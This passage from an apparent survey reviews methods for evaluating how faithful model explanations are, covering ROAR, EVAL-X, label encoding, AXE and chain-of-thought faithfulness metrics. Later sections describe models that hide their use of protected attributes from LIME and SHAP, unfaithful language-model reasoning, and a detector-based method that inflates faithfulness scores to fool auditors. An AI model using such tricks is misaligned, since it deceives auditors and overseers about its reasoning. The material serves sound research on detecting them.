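A classifier trained on full texts may do badly on a rationale because the rationale lacks information or because it is an unfamiliar kind of input. To separate these causes, Carton and colleagues trained a new RoBERTa classifier on rationales alone and tested it on rationales. They compared its accuracy with that of the classifier trained on full texts, both on full texts and on rationales.

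Retraining improved accuracy on rationales in four of the six datasets, with a significant gain on e-SNLI. In three of those four, the retrained classifier was also more accurate on rationales than the ordinary classifier was on full texts. Carton and colleagues describe this as a difference between a rationale's incidental fidelity, which is its fidelity for an existing model, and its potential fidelity, which is the fidelity it could have for a model adapted to it.

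The experiment also shows that a drop in probability is a poor guide to accuracy. On MultiRC, keeping only the rationale lowered the probability the ordinary classifier gave its prediction by 0.15 on average, yet its accuracy rose. On the short film reviews, the average drop was almost the same, but accuracy fell.

Rationale-only training also has a flaw, because the new classifier can learn from how people mark a text as well as from the words they mark. In the Wikipedia comments, annotators marked about 35% of the words in personal attacks but less than 5% in harmless comments, so a classifier could learn that an empty rationale means "no attack". In e-SNLI, the rationales cover nearly 40% of the text when one sentence follows from the other, and 16% when the sentences are unrelated. Some of the gain from retraining on e-SNLI may come from the length of the rationale. Carton and colleagues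 didn't test this, but shuffling the words or equalising the lengths would give some idea of the effect.

*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* applied the approach to a larger problem, sorting pathology reports into 69 primary cancer sites. Its main classifier reached 88.5% accuracy when trained on full reports, 88.1% when trained on reports without the rationales, and 80.1% when trained on rationales alone. The researchers conclude that the models use much more of a report than the passages specialists highlight, which make up only about 4% of the words. Accuracy fell only slightly without the rationales, which supports that conclusion. The 80.1% figure is harder to interpret, because that classifier was trained on passages averaging 14 words but tested on full reports averaging 549.

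In the same project, cancer sites with more training examples had better sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness. The researchers suspect that the classifiers were more confident on common cancers, and doubt that specialists write worse rationales for rare ones. Anyone who used sufficiency to discard bad rationales would therefore tend to discard those for rare cancers.

### Removing features and retraining

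ROAR (Remove and Retrain), introduced in 2019, also trains a new classifier, but on inputs without the features that the attribution method under test ranks as most important. The researcher removes each test input's top-ranked features too, then measures how much less accurate the new classifier is than the original. A larger drop in accuracy is better, since it suggests that the method found the features that mattered. The altered test inputs are no longer unfamiliar, because the new classifier was trained on inputs altered in the same way.

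Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) report in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that in the 2019 tests, many gradient-based attributions were often no better than randomly assigned importance scores.

However, ROAR tests whether a new model could do the task without the features, which is different from whether the old model used them. Suppose "portable" and "emergency" nearly always occur together in the first hospital's reports. M uses only "portable", and the explanation correctly ranks it first. When the researcher removes "portable" and retrains, the new classifier learns to use "emergency" and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a bad score.

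Recursive ROAR, a later variant for text, deals with this kind of redundancy. It removes a few words, retrains the model, and computes new attributions from the retrained model to decide which words to remove next. After the first round removes "portable", the retrained model relies on "emergency", so the next round removes that word and accuracy finally falls. However, each round explains a different model. A good result therefore shows that the attribution method works on a series of related models, but not that its explanation of a particular prediction by M is faithful.

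Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, object to retraining in general because the retrained model is no longer the one that researchers wanted to explain. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, point out that a flexible learner can recover information that the explanation never contained. A stronger learner recovers more from the same explanation, so changing the learner's architecture can reverse the ranking of two explanations.

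### How a selection can give away the label

Retraining creates another problem, known as label encoding. The choice of which features to show can reveal the prediction, even if the features are irrelevant. Hsia and colleagues describe an explanation that is a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. A classifier trained on these explanations will recover every prediction from the punctuation mark.

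This happens in practice with methods that train two networks together, a selector that picks the features and a predictor that classifies from them. Jethani and colleagues trained one such method, L2X, on handwritten digits and limited the selector to one pixel per image. The predictor's accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image. A single pixel can't distinguish ten digits, but the selector had classified the image itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues prove that one feature is always enough for such a code if the label depends entirely on the input and there are at least as many features as classes.

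In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition of encoding. An explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. In one of their examples, an explanation shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it isn't. Height is unrelated to pneumonia, but anyone who knows how the explanation chooses features can tell from seeing height that pneumonia is likely. An explanation that always shows the same features can't encode, because its selection carries no information about the label.

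Encoding can be much less obvious. For the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," an explanation method could use "not great" to determine that the review is negative, then highlight "terrible". That word is a stronger sign of a negative review in general, but here it describes the reviewer's day. Similarly, for a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, makes a heart scan the relevant test for predicting survival, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more relevant. An explanation that shows only the relevant scan or X-ray hides the troponin result that determined which one to show.

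Puli and colleagues reduce the troponin case to three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label matches x₁ 90% of the time when x₃ is 1, and matches x₂ 90% of the time when x₃ is 0. The encoding explanation shows x₁ when x₃ is 1 and x₂ when x₃ is 0, but never shows x₃ itself. Someone who knew only that x₁ is 1 should be 70% sure that the label is 1, since x₁ helps predict the label in half of all cases and is uninformative in the rest. Someone who also knew that the explanation showed x₁ could be 90% sure.

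The ROAR score falls for this explanation. The table gives the best accuracy a retrained classifier could reach after removal, both for this explanation and for two others that each show one fixed feature for every input.

| Explanation shows | Encodes the label? | Best accuracy after removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂, whichever is in charge | Yes | 50% |
| Always x₁ | No | 70% |
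| Always x₃ | No | 70% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible ROAR score. Puli and colleagues prove that the same happens if the researcher deletes the features instead of masking them.

### Scorers trained on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to detect encoding. They train a separate evaluator on inputs from which features are removed at random, each by a coin flip. Because the removals don't depend on any explanation, the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from which features an explanation selects. It learns only to predict the label from the values of the features that remain. The researcher then gives it the features that an explanation selects and records its accuracy.

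On the digits, they compared L2X with INVASE, which also trains a selector and predictor together; BASE-X, a baseline built for the comparison; and their own method, REAL-X.

| Method | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% or so expected from guessing, which shows that its selections encode the prediction. REAL-X does best, partly because it trains its own predictor on random subsets, just as EVAL-X does. In a separate check that didn't involve EVAL-X, two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57. This is evidence of plausibility, and it suggests at least that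 the features REAL-X selected were medically relevant.

The random subsets resemble some explanations much more than others. A digit image has 784 pixels, and coin flips keep about 392 of them, so in practice the evaluator is never trained on an image with one pixel left. This hardly matters for L2X, since no evaluator could identify a digit from one pixel. It matters more for explanations that keep, say, 5% of an image, because a low score may again reflect an unfamiliar input.

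EVAL-X is worse at detecting explanations that omit a feature which determines what other features matter. Jethani and colleagues' tests on artificial data include such a feature. On the first of three datasets, REAL-X selected it every time and L2X only 24.3% of the time, but their EVAL-X accuracies were 68.6% and 68.4%. In the three-feature example, an evaluator given only the selected value will predict that the label matches it. This prediction is right 90% of the time for the encoding explanation, 70% if the explanation always shows x₁, and 50% if it always shows x₃. The encoding explanation again scores highest, with the same accuracy that a classifier could reach from all three features.

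Puli and colleagues prove a more exact version of this using log-probabilities instead of accuracy. An explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding. But explanations usually have to be short, and a short explanation may not be able to reach that score. An encoding explanation can then score higher than one that doesn't encode. Hsia and colleagues also show that people can deliberately inflate EVAL-X scores. Puli and colleagues propose an alternative, STRIPE-X, which builds on a measure of how much information the selection gives about the label beyond the selected values. In the three-feature example, this measure is about 0.15 bits for the encoding explanation and zero for the other two.

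Puli and colleagues prove that STRIPE-X scores every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. It therefore places an explanation that always shows x₃, which carries no information about the label on its own, above one that shows the feature the label depends on for that input. It would also place an explanation that shows every patient's hair colour above one that shows the relevant heart scan but omits the blood test. A user who wants to know what the prediction was based on may well find an incomplete answer more useful than an irrelevant one, so STRIPE-X is better suited to detecting concealment than to choosing the most informative explanation.

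They also used STRIPE-X on a large language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews. In the proceedings version of the paper, they report that these explanations encoded the label even though the prompt asked for ones that didn't.

In the form described so far, EVAL-X learns from the true labels, so its scores concern the task. Hsia and colleagues observe that it tests whether the selected text justifies the label more than whether an explanation describes a model. For the pneumonia report, an EVAL-X evaluator trained on confirmed diagnoses would replace G.

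Jethani and colleagues allow for a version that learns the explained model's outputs instead. This is closer to measuring faithfulness, but the evaluator's predictions still depend on which features usually accompany the visible ones. Suppose that 80% of the reports that mention consolidation also have the "portable" tag, and that M gives pneumonia 0.90 with the tag and 0.30 without it. Given "consolidation" alone, an evaluator that has learned M's outputs should predict 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. For a report with the tag, the sufficiency of "consolidation" is then 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12, compared with 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 when M itself is the scorer. The evaluator has correctly learned M's average output for reports that mention consolidation, but the resulting score attributes the tag's effect to "consolidation".

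F-Fidelity is a compromise that stays closer to the explained model. It fine-tunes a copy of that model on randomly masked inputs. The masks don't depend on the explanation, so they contain no code for the copy to learn. During scoring, it removes only a random share of the features that the explanation marks as important, which keeps the altered inputs similar to those used in fine-tuning. The scores still describe the copy, and fine-tuning may have changed how much it relies on the tag. A researcher can check how often the copy and the original agree on full inputs, but they may agree while relying on different words.

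### Predicting the model's output from the top features

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* introduced AXE, the test that uses similar cases instead of altered inputs, for tabular data such as credit records. For each prediction, AXE takes the explanation's few top-ranked features and finds the cases in the dataset most similar on those features alone. It then checks whether the explained model's outputs for these neighbours correctly predict its output for the original case. AXE draws the neighbours from the whole dataset, regardless of which features the explanation chose for them, so an explanation that encodes the prediction in its choice of features does not raise its score by doing so.

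The researchers tested AXE on ten models that base their decisions on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but hide this by leading LIME or SHAP to name a harmless "foil" feature instead. AXE scored explanations that named the protected attribute between 0.955 and 1.000, and those that named a foil between 0.680 and 0.765. It ranked the correct explanation first for all ten models. A measure of how much the output changes when the top feature changes got three of the ten wrong, and a companion measure that changes the unimportant features got seven wrong.

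However, explanations that named the foils still scored around 0.7, even though the models didn't use them. The predictor can reach that score if one class is much more common than the other, or if the foil varies with the protected attribute. An AXE score of 0.75 therefore means little without the score of an irrelevant feature on the same data. In the pneumonia example, most reports with "consolidation" also have the tag, so AXE would give a good score to an explanation that names only "consolidation".

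AXE is also coarse when it scores a single explanation. For one diabetes prediction with five neighbours, the researchers report scores of 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for plain gradients. A different prediction for just one neighbour would have changed a score by 0.2, which is the gap between adjacent methods.

Selbæk and Hammer go further and fit almost nothing, so no trained model can make up for a bad explanation. They convert an explanation method's output into a curve for each feature, showing how much each value raises or lowers the prediction. To predict a new case, they read one number off each curve and add them up, adjusting only the overall level. The score is the share of the variation in the explained model's outputs that this sum reproduces on unseen data.

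One paper compared four explanation methods on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones. SHAP did best on the real data, where the features depend on one another. Where the features were independent, it did slightly worse than partial dependence, a method that sets a feature to each value in turn and averages the model's predictions. That result agrees with the paper's proof that summed partial dependence curves are the best possible additive summary of a model when features are independent.

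SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer first have to average the SHAP and LIME scores into curves. They used 20 bins per feature and didn't test other numbers. Because the prediction is a sum, an explanation scores worse when the model combines features in ways that no sum can reproduce. The score evaluates an explanation method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the reason given to one loan applicant was accurate.

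### Logistic regression as a standard for language models

Outside classifiers have also been used to evaluate explanations written in prose. Patil (2025), in *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to classify texts and explain its answers. Patil also trained a logistic regression model on each dataset and identified the five words or two-word phrases that most influenced its prediction for each text. Coverage is the share of those terms that appear in the language model's explanation, calculated separately for terms that support the predicted class and terms that count against it.

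| Dataset | Supporting terms, correct answers | Supporting terms, wrong answers | Opposing terms, correct answers | Opposing terms, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia entries by topic | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| News articles by topic | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| Film reviews | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.156 | 0.172 |
| Emotions in online comments | 0.282 | 0.266 | 0.251 | 0.249 |

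On the first three datasets, explanations of correct answers mention more supporting terms and fewer opposing ones than explanations of wrong answers do. The differences are clear for topics and small for film reviews. For emotions, the 95% confidence intervals for both differences include zero.

Patil calls the comparison useful but partial, because logistic regression captures only some of the cues that a language model can use. For example, DeepSeek-R1 classified almost all of the film reviews correctly, yet its explanations contained less than a quarter of the supporting terms. The explanations may have left out words that DeepSeek-R1 relied on, or DeepSeek-R1 may have judged the reviews by whole phrases, irony and context that logistic regression can't represent. In the second case, a faithful explanation should get a low score. Coverage can't distinguish these possibilities, because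 it is calculated without testing what DeepSeek-R1 does when a word is missing.

High coverage is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. Words such as "goal" and "striker" are strong evidence that an article is about sport, so even someone who had never seen the model would mention them to justify that label. Coverage is therefore closer to a measure of agreement with human annotators than to a removal test. Judges that read written explanations and label them faithful or unfaithful raise a similar problem.

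### Choosing a scorer and reporting it

The table matches each kind of scorer to the question it can answer.

| Scorer | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The explained model | How does this model's output change when parts of the input are missing? | Altered inputs may be unfamiliar to it |
| A ready-made outside classifier | How much evidence for the label does that classifier find in the selection? | It may use different evidence from the explained model |
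| A classifier trained only on rationales | Can a new model learn the task from the selected parts? | It can learn from the choice or length of the selection |
| ROAR | How well can a new model do without the selected features? | Other features can stand in for them, and encoding can earn the best score |
| Recursive ROAR | Does the attribution method keep finding useful features as models are retrained? | Each round explains a different model |
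| EVAL-X, trained on true labels | What do the selected values say about the label? | It can miss a concealed deciding feature |
| EVAL-X, trained on the model's outputs, or AXE | What do the selected values say about the model's output? | Features that merely accompany the ones used get credit |
| F-Fidelity | How does a fine-tuned copy of the model respond to removal? | The copy may use different features |
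| STRIPE-X | Does the choice of features give away the label? | It can prefer an irrelevant explanation to an incomplete one |
| Summed feature effects | How much of the model's behaviour do the explanations reproduce? | It can't represent combined effects |
| Logistic regression's top words | Does the explanation mention words that a simple model finds useful? | It never tests the explained model |

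Studies that use an outside scorer should use several and report the results separately. If explanations rank the same under logistic regression, RoBERTa and an evaluator trained on random subsets, the ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of one classifier. The ranking could still be wrong for the explained model, since all three might score "consolidation" higher than that model does. The explained model should be one of the scorers when its probabilities are available.

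Papers should report each scorer's accuracy on full inputs, and where possible on reduced ones, alongside its faithfulness scores. Even a classifier that can't do the task will produce faithfulness scores. On MultiRC, Carton and colleagues found that no setting of logistic regression had more than trivial accuracy, yet the normalized scores of the human rationales still rose as they varied the regularization strength. A paper that omitted the accuracy could have presented that rise as an improvement in the rationales.

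Readers also need to know which texts the scorer was trained on, whether those texts were complete or had parts removed, whether the removals depended on the explanations, and whether the training targets were true labels or the explained model's outputs. Without knowing the targets, a reader can't tell whether an EVAL-X score measures how well an explanation predicts the disease or the diagnostic model's output.

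Researchers should train each scorer with several random seeds and report the spread. Hsia and colleagues trained five EVAL-X evaluators that differed only in their seed and scored the same explanations of film reviews with each. Average accuracy was 77.6% ± 6.5 percentage points for five-word explanations and 92.4% ± 0.2 points for hundred-word explanations. If two methods each select five words, a three-point lead for one of them could easily disappear with another seed.

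## Testing the metrics: random explanations, known answers and deliberate inflation

A researcher who has chosen an operator, a formula and a reference classifier still needs to know whether a faithful explanation will score better than an unfaithful one. Checking this requires pairs of explanations where it is already clear which one is more faithful. The easiest pair to make is a real attribution and a set of random numbers.

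### Real attributions against random ones

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) used four attribution methods to explain one classifier's prediction for the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked last of the four on sufficiency but first on a metric that counts how many words must be removed before the label changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that even sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse each other's rankings, so a disagreement alone doesn't show which metric to trust.

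Chan and colleagues therefore measured diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. To estimate it, they drew a text at random, explained the classifier's prediction with one of six attribution variants, and paired the result with an explanation that gave each word a random score between 0 and 1. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier (BERT or a smaller convolutional network) and dataset (one of three). The table shows the average share of pairs in which each metric gave the real attribution the better score.

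| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (does the probability rise in step with importance as words return?) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of each word's importance with the effect of removing it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
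| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best and needed little computation, so Chan and colleagues recommend them. The last metric appears to do worse than chance, but mostly because of ties. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually score 0, and a tie counts as a failure.

Comprehensiveness also failed to score the real attribution above the random one about a quarter of the time. The metric may have been right in some of these cases, because the experiment only assumes that the real attribution is nearly always more faithful. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with a probability above 1 − ε, their estimate is within ε of the true diagnosticity. They presume that ε is small but don't measure it. If ε were 0.2, a measured 76% could mean a true diagnosticity anywhere from 56% to 96%.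 Four of the six attribution variants are gradient methods, and many gradient methods were often no better than random scores in the 2019 ROAR tests on images.

The result also depends on the attributions and texts in the pairs. Zhao and Aletras made the same comparison with other methods and datasets and found that ordinary comprehensiveness ranked the real attribution higher in only 39.4% of cases.

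Even if a metric always scored real explanations above random ones, that would show little, because random explanations are easy to beat. Someone could explain a classifier's predictions on film reviews by looking words up in a list of positive and negative adjectives, without running the classifier. That explanation would rank "wonderful" above "the", as the classifier probably does, so it would usually beat a random one. A researcher comparing LIME with SHAP needs a metric that can distinguish between two sensible rankings, and the random test doesn't measure that ability.

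Researchers still use the random baseline to reassure themselves that a metric is sound. Spieker and colleagues, in their work on equally accurate models, also computed a rank-correlation score for faithfulness, which averaged 0.63 for SHAP on house prices and 0.29 on wine quality. Random attributions scored about zero, which they take as confirmation that the metric's design didn't cause the faults they found in the explanations. But an attribution that ranked features by how useful they generally are for predicting house prices might also score well above zero, regardless of which features the particular model had used.

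### An edge detector among the saliency maps

A harder test for a metric is an explanation that looks sensible but has no connection with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a classifier. They compared its maps with those of four saliency methods on a single network, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They overwrote up to 100 pixels in each image, about a tenth of the total.

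Real methods scored better on AOPC when the most important pixels were removed first. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, came first when the removed pixels were filled with the average colour, and SHAP came first with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, where a small drop is good, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient × input coming last.

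One of the two versions of AOPC gave a top score to maps made without the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest this happened because an edge detector gives low importance to large, even patches of colour, and overwriting those with an average colour removes little that any classifier would need. SHAP and gradient × input were at a disadvantage for a different reason. They give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, so removing the least important pixels first removes the opposing evidence, which should raise the network's confidence. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its confidence had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat a random order.

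Tomsett and colleagues also used a reliability test from psychology to measure how consistently the metrics rank saliency methods from one image to the next. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when every image gives the same ranking and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha for any version of the metrics was 0.48, partly because the edge detector's rank was consistent across images. Without the edge detector, alpha was 0.37 for that version and 0.13 for the version that used random colours instead of the average colour.

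Agreement may be low because one method really does explain frogs better and another trucks, which wouldn't be a fault in the metric. But the way scores varied between classes suggests another cause. Frog images generally scored better when the most important pixels were removed first and worse when the least important were removed first, as one would expect if the network's confidence in "frog" falls easily whichever pixels are overwritten. Averaging over 10,000 images smooths out such effects, and the confidence intervals around Tomsett and colleagues' averages are very narrow, but these effects can still distort the score for a single image.

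They tested only one network and one dataset, and they present the results as proof that these metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They also point out that a reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing. Checking this requires a correct explanation to compare with.

### Models with a known reason

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of model whose behaviour is at least partly known. Researchers build a glass-box model by hand, so they understand its behaviour completely. They train a grey-box model on data altered to make it rely on a particular cue, so they have some confidence that it uses the cue but do not fully know how it reasons. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists transparent models that researchers have used to check explanation methods, including linear models, decision trees and small networks with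 hand-set parameters. Such models can also test the metrics, because a good metric should give their correct explanations good scores.

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four metrics, including the region-by-region AOPC of Samek and colleagues, on decision trees, whose correct explanations can be read from the trees themselves. They trained the trees on two collections of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, one with black backgrounds and one with textures. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of tests on single pixels, so the explanation consists of the pixels tested along the way, weighted using the impurity measure that the tree used to choose its tests. None of the metrics gave these explanations a perfect score, and the best was 30% away from it. The researchers conclude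 that current metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

Their conclusion is too broad, at least for AOPC. Correct attributions don't all have the same AOPC, since the perfect attributions for the toy models f₁ and f₂ scored 0.75 and 0.90. An imperfect score may therefore be due to the tree rather than a fault in the metric. The weights are also questionable, because impurity reflects how well a test sorts the training images, not how much the pixel affects the output for this image. It is also unclear whether results from simple models apply to large networks. Tomsett and colleagues had tried to make correct saliency maps with very simple models, and found that the results did not reliably predict what happened with complex ones.

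Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ran a grey-box test on film reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then planted cues that matched the labels. Some reviews received an extra word such as "excellent" or "awful". Others received a whole sentence, or had common words replaced so that, for example, "a" went with one label and "the" with the other. Because the original wording was useless for predicting the labels, a network that learned the task had to use the cues.

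For each text, they then searched for the word ranking with the best combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If the two metrics measured reliance perfectly, this ranking would put the planted words at the top. The table shows the share of planted words that each explanation ranked high enough (1 is best).

| Planted cue | Best-scoring ranking | LIME | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
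| Extra word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Extra word, one class only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Extra sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Extra sentence, one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Replaced words, one class only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The metrics pass easily when the cue is one word. They also do well when only one class has an extra sentence, because deleting the sentence turns the review into an ordinary example of the other class. They do worse when both classes have cues, which Zhou and Shah attribute to the limits of deletion. Deleting "the" doesn't put "a" in its place, so the altered text never resembles the other class.

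Part of the shortfall may arise because the answer key includes words the network doesn't use. A network can recognise "Surely recommend it!" from a single word and ignore most of the replaced words in a long review, so an explanation that leaves some of these words out could be correct. But that can't explain why gradients recovered slightly more of the sentences planted in both classes than the best-scoring ranking did (0.70 against 0.67), even though gradients had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the five established methods on ordinary reviews.

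The correct explanation was also known for the ten deliberately discriminatory models used to test AXE, and the measures based on altering features again sometimes ranked the wrong explanation higher.

### Two edited models, one answer

Random words are obvious nonsense, so they can't serve as the bad explanation when explanations are sentences. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) instead uses two edited copies of a language model. For example, one copy is given the claim that Rihanna is a researcher and the other the claim that she is a lawyer, so both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which a metric, applied to one copy, scores that copy's explanation higher than the other's.

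The tests covered seven metrics and two models, Qwen (7 billion parameters) and Gemma (9 billion). The seven don't include sufficiency or AOPC, but several apply the same logic to the model's written reasoning instead of its input. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes inserts errors. For these three, a large effect on the answer counts as a sign that the model was using its reasoning. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, so a small effect is better. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words influence both the answer and the explanation.

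| Metric | Fact-checking: Qwen | Fact-checking: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Multi-step questions: Qwen | Multi-step questions: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
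| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.475 | 0.560 |

No metric passed every test. Filler Tokens had the highest score in the table, 0.824 for fact-checking with Qwen, but also one of the lowest, 0.280 for the same task with Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that truncated reasoning is so unlike a model's normal input that the drop measures the model's reaction to strange text, as can happen with images when part of a photograph is blacked out. Paraphrasing, which keeps the text natural, was the most consistent metric. It scored significantly above 0.5 in five of eight measurements, though never by much. On multi-step questions, no metric was significantly better than chance.

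The table omits two metrics that return only a yes or no, or the difference between two such results, because most of their pairs were ties and they scored close to zero. Early Answering's score also fell, from 0.752 to 0.030 for Qwen on fact-checking, when the metric recorded only whether the answer changed.

The table also leaves out the fourth task, analogies, where the answer key is doubtful. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether each edited copy predicted its own explanation better than the other copy's. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies. CC-SHAP scored 0.939 on analogies with Gemma, which would be the study's best result if the edits had worked. All the tasks share another weakness, because the researchers wrote most of the explanations to match the edits, and an edited copy could still give the expected answer for some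 other reason.

Some newer work trains models to be unfaithful from the start. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trains models on artificial problems, some of which contain a shortcut that lets the model skip an intermediate step. One consistency-based measure of unfaithfulness passed the test, staying higher on the shortcut problems than on the full dataset throughout training. But it rose in several stages as the model learned the intermediate step, while a second measure rose only once, near the end. Researchers using different measures would therefore disagree about when the model became unfaithful.

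Human labels are a weaker kind of answer key. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares metrics with people's judgements of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, and reports in its title that the metrics fail where models are wrong. Its preparatory checks also found that the documented meanings of the benchmark's four label codes did not match the data, so anyone who relied on the documentation would have scored the metrics against the wrong answers.

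### Raising the scores without changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues studied what happens when someone deliberately builds a model to score well on the metrics, unlike the models in the tests so far. Their method relies on the fact that a text with missing words is easy to recognise.

1. They choose a classifier and an attribution method, and treat the top 10% of tokens as the rationale.
2. From each training text they make two more inputs, the rationale alone and the text without the rationale.
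3. They train a second network, the case detector, to recognise which kind of input it has received and, for the two partial kinds, which class the classifier predicted for the whole text. With two classes, there are five possible cases.
4. They put the detector in front of the classifier. If the input is a whole text, the classifier handles it as before. If it is the rationale for a positive prediction, the system returns a probability of 1 for "positive". If it is the remainder of such a text, the system returns 0.

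Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 when its rationale is removed. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3. With the detector in place, the second probability becomes 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the highest value possible for that review, even though the rationale is the same.

The table gives results for the film reviews in *ERASER* and for BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but here lower sufficiency is better, as elsewhere.

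| Dataset and attribution | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Film reviews, Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

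Comprehensiveness for attention on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, more than twice LIME's score without inflation. Sufficiency improved less on the film reviews because the original classifier already gave its prediction an average probability of 85.8% on the rationale alone, which left little room for improvement. The F1 score stayed the same on both datasets, except with attention on MultiRC, where it fell slightly from 71.4 to 70.3, presumably because the detector misclassified some whole texts as partial.

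A defender of the metrics could correctly reply that the system with the detector is a different model, which returns 0 when the rationale is missing, and that comprehensiveness measures this accurately. But this reply concedes that the score depends on behaviour users will never encounter, because they will send only whole texts, on which the system behaves like the original classifier.

How much the attack matters depends on who controls the model. The risk is small for researchers who compare attribution methods on a public classifier, since nobody has built that classifier around one of the methods. It is much greater for an auditor who receives both the model and its explanations from the same company. The same effect could also arise without intent to deceive. Training a network for high comprehensiveness makes it less confident when its rationale is missing, and it can do this by learning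 to recognise incomplete texts.

Hsia and colleagues also inflated scores on EVAL-X, the separate evaluator that Jethani and colleagues designed to detect label encoding. Their simplest method asks the classifier only for its label. It then divides how often each word in the review occurs in training texts with that label by how often it occurs in those with the other label, and returns the words with the highest ratios. The evaluator's average accuracy on these explanations was 61.5% with one word, 83.7% with ten and 91.7% with fifty, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. Hsia and colleagues count an explanation as detected if accuracy drops by more than 10%, so their explanations of ten or more words went undetected.

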